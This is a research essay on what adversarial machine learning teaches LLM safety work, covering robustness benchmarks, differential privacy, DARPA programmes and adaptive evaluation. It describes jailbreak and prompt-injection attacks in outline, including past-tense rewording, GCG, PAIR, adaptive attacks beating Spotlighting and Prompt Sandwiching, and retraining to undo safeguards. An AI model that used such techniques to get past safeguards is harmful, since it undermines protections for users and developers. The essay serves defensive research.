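In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from around 2024, Carlini addressed researchers working on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He told them that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem, and that they should therefore avoid any problem that contains it.

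A problem contains the adversarial example problem if solving it requires a neural network to behave correctly on every input an attacker might choose. Building a filter that recognises every malicious email is one example. Preventing an agent from sending money after it has read an email doesn't require this, because the transfer can be blocked even if the email fools the agent's model.

Carlini supported the warning with examples of weak and strong work. The weak example was a defence from a leading security conference, with 92% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When he ran the researchers' own attack on some of the images, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

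For the strong work, he plotted the best accuracy under a standard attack on CIFAR-10. In 2020 the trend pointed to about 90% by the time of the talk, but progress levelled off.

He expects language models to be harder, mainly because he doesn't think anyone can tell whether a defence for them works. For an image defence, he says he can find out in two days.

In the questions after the talk, someone objected that text might be easier to defend than images, because it offers an attacker far fewer possibilities than the million or so continuous values in an image. Carlini agreed that it might, but repeated that he would have no way to know. Language also carries meaning that a separate classifier can check. Detectors for altered images mostly failed, but filters on prompts and answers, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, have done well in tests.

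More fundamentally, some people can't take the advice. Anyone who offers a chat model to the public will have attackers among the users, and somebody has to work on stopping them. Carlini himself has continued to work on this. The warning is more useful to researchers who still have a choice, for instance between a plan that depends on a neural network detecting every deception and one that would work even if the network were fooled.

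### Simpler problems with measurable results

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite lesson. They blame the lack of progress on researchers who pursued better benchmark numbers without testing their defences rigorously. They see the norm ball as an advantage because it gave everyone the same clear goal.

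They want language model researchers to have goals of that kind again. For example, a study could test whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs, a narrow behaviour that is much easier to detect than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model not to reveal a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, so if they failed to find one, they would know their search was too weak.

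This would replace a check that no longer works. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always succeed by substituting a different picture, so if a defence seems to survive such an attack, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt, so a failed attack may mean either a good defence or a bad attack.

Schwinn and colleagues give the best objection to their own proposal. Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. People found that trick after automated attacks had missed it. A researcher who studied only slurs or hidden keys might never have come across it.

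Certified accuracy is simple, reproducible and measurable, but it has led to hardly any public use of certificates in language model safeguards. A clear measure helps researchers track their progress on the problem they chose, but they have to find out separately whether anyone needs the answer.

Schwinn and colleagues disagree with Carlini less than it seems. In his paper with Rando and colleagues, Carlini also recommends smaller, well-defined problems, arguing that people who can't solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving a vague one. His warning is about problems that someone has to solve for a system to be safe, while Schwinn and colleagues mostly discuss what academics can usefully measure.

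### Rewards for better scores

Cullen and colleagues would start from applications when choosing what to research. They think publishing conventions that favour record results have discouraged papers that only compare how much memory, time and other resources different certificates need. Researchers also keep testing on the same few image datasets, and the results may not carry over to a company's own data.

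Even the scores have sometimes hardly risen, as on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Cullen and colleagues suggest mapping which kinds of input a test set covers and creating new data to fill the gaps.

The same incentives seem to affect work on jailbreaks. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a leading machine learning conference, compares this work to the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to classify photographs more accurately. Many papers report an attack that succeeds slightly more often than the last one. Yet researchers still test defences with the original GCG attack rather than its successors, so the improvements seem to have had little use. Some colleagues replied that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough.

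Working from applications has practical problems too. Cullen and colleagues admit that academics have no easy access to companies' risk procedures, and that a test in one company might generalize poorly to others. Applications also change, so a researcher who began with a company's photo classifier in 2019 could have had a very different product to protect by 2023.

Even so, this approach might have prepared the field better, because a jailbreak resembles the spam and malware that Gilmer and colleagues described in 2018 much more than it resembles a photograph with slightly altered pixels.

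### Differential privacy and research that pays late

Defenders of certified robustness reply that basic research can take decades to become useful, so present use is a poor measure of its value. Differential privacy, which Cullen and colleagues offer as a contrast, gives this reply some support. They trace it to work published in 2006, and OpenDP, the open software project they admire, dates from 2020, 14 years later. Only nine years have passed since 2017, when the aircraft proofs and the first certified training appeared.

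The two guarantees have a good deal in common, since both limit how much a change to an input can affect an output. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Here ε is a privacy budget, not a distance. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the hospital can meet the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published figure is off by about 2 on average, which is negligible for a count of 10,000 but large for a count of 5.

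This example suggests why differential privacy was easier to put into practice. Nobody has to judge whether a result is harmful, because the definition concerns only the presence of one record. The guarantee holds regardless of what an attacker knows or does with the result. It also covers repeated questions, because the budgets add up. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 have a total budget of 5, and the hospital can refuse further questions when the total gets too high. The hospital adds the noise itself, in a few lines of code, whatever model or statistic it uses.

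Practical use then raised new research questions. Cullen and colleagues cite work on rounding errors that weakened the privacy guarantee and on side channels, which leak information through something other than the published result. Researchers working on certificates later encountered rounding errors too.

The comparison has limits. Cullen and colleagues report that OpenDP quickly won support among researchers and developers, but this is weaker evidence than a count of products that rely on it. They also mention privacy researchers' concern that companies may use privacy guarantees as advertising.

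This guarantee is also weaker for language models. Rando and colleagues point out that a model can learn the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and encyclopaedia articles without seeing the book. Protecting each record separately does little to protect a fact that appears in many of them. If a secret occurs in 100 records, a privacy budget of 0.5 per record allows a factor of e⁵⁰ between the two probabilities, which is too large to protect the secret. A position paper co-written by Carlini also warns that private training built on large public models could reduce privacy overall, because people would have to send their data to a company with enough computing power to run the model.

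People adopted differential privacy where its definition matched what they wanted to protect. It shows that a guarantee can take more than a decade to reach wide use, but it is one example, chosen because it succeeded. Almost any lack of results is also consistent with the claim that research may become useful late, so that claim can't help anyone choose between two directions. A stronger defence of certificates would cite tools that other people already use, such as verifiers that can check properties of small control networks.

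### Where funding and researchers went

DARPA (2019), the American military's research agency, announced a programme named Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), using the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. The programme's page, DARPA's *GARD*, describes its two main aims as developing a theory of why machine learning systems are vulnerable and creating defences to work against broad categories of attack.

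DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025. The programme was ending as planned, so the lack of a 2025 request does not show whether it succeeded. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences.

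Most of what GARD made public is for testing defences. DARPA (2021) released a testbed, datasets and tools in December 2021. They include a set of deliberately simple defences that researchers can practise attacking, and Armory, a platform for repeatable tests. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers defend and evaluate models.

A later DARPA programme, SABER, is building a team to attack military AI systems under realistic conditions. The agency says that attacks such as adversarial patches (printed patterns that fool a camera's software) have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, and that the battlefield risks remain largely unknown. After years of work on defences, DARPA was still trying to establish how serious the threat was.

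Some researchers who built the first certificates also changed direction. Zico Kolter, who helped develop certified training and randomized smoothing, was one of the four researchers who introduced GCG in 2023. Eric Wong, his co-author on certified training, worked on SmoothLLM and the PAIR attack that same year. Their experience with image classifiers was evidently useful for work on language models, even though the certificates mostly did not carry over.

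### Adaptive evaluation

The most useful rule to carry over is probably that researchers should test their own defences with attacks designed to break them, as Carlini and colleagues urged in 2019. Serious evaluators of jailbreak defences now expect such tests, and OpenAI used adaptive attackers when it tested Astra.

Nasr and colleagues say that researchers no longer test most language model defences against strong adaptive attacks, and they consider this part of the field worse off than research on image classifiers was a decade earlier.

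Spotlighting marks text with special symbols to help a model separate the user's request from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. In tests against these defences, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Such tests now take more work. Carlini (2020) recalls in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he and three colleagues needed only two months to break thirteen image defences. To test language model defences, Nasr and colleagues added a contest with more than 500 participants to their automated attacks. Schwinn and colleagues had predicted in February 2025 that outsiders would rarely test language model defences this thoroughly because of the resources needed. The study by Nasr and colleagues appeared eight months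 later, but many of its contributors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so it doesn't refute the prediction for ordinary university groups.

### Four questions for a new direction

These lessons suggest questions a researcher could ask before starting. We can try them on a current research direction, the "un-finetunable" model, which is meant to stay harmless even if someone downloads its weights and retrains it. This direction matters because a developer who publishes the weights can't rely on filters or account controls.

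Success in this case requires a network to withstand everything an attacker might do, and the attacker has more power than in the original problem. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker can change the model as well as the prompt, and that combining the two has already broken many proposed defences. Carlini would advise researchers to choose another problem, at least if they hope to stop every attack.

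At present, it is difficult for other people to check whether a solution works. An attacker can often adjust a thousand times as many numbers in a model's weights as in an input, and a retraining attack has many settings that a tester could choose badly. Researchers could follow Schwinn and colleagues by hiding a harmless key in a model and measuring how much computing it takes to recover it. This measurement would not be a proof, but different groups could compare their results.

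Researchers should ask who would act differently because of a partial result. Suppose restoring a dangerous skill takes 10 hours on one graphics processor for an ordinary model and 1,000 hours for a protected one. At an assumed $2 an hour, the attacker's bill rises from $20 to $2,000. That might discourage a curious amateur but is unlikely to stop a criminal group. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day. Before starting work, researchers should therefore ask developers of open models how large an increase in the attacker's costs would change a decision to release a model.

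Researchers choosing a direction can ask what would remain useful if the target changed again. A model that has lost its knowledge of a dangerous subject might regain it from documents the user supplies, or by searching the web as an agent. Protection against retraining would then matter less, but a good method for measuring what a model can still do after an attack would remain useful. This is a reason to build the measurement before the defence.
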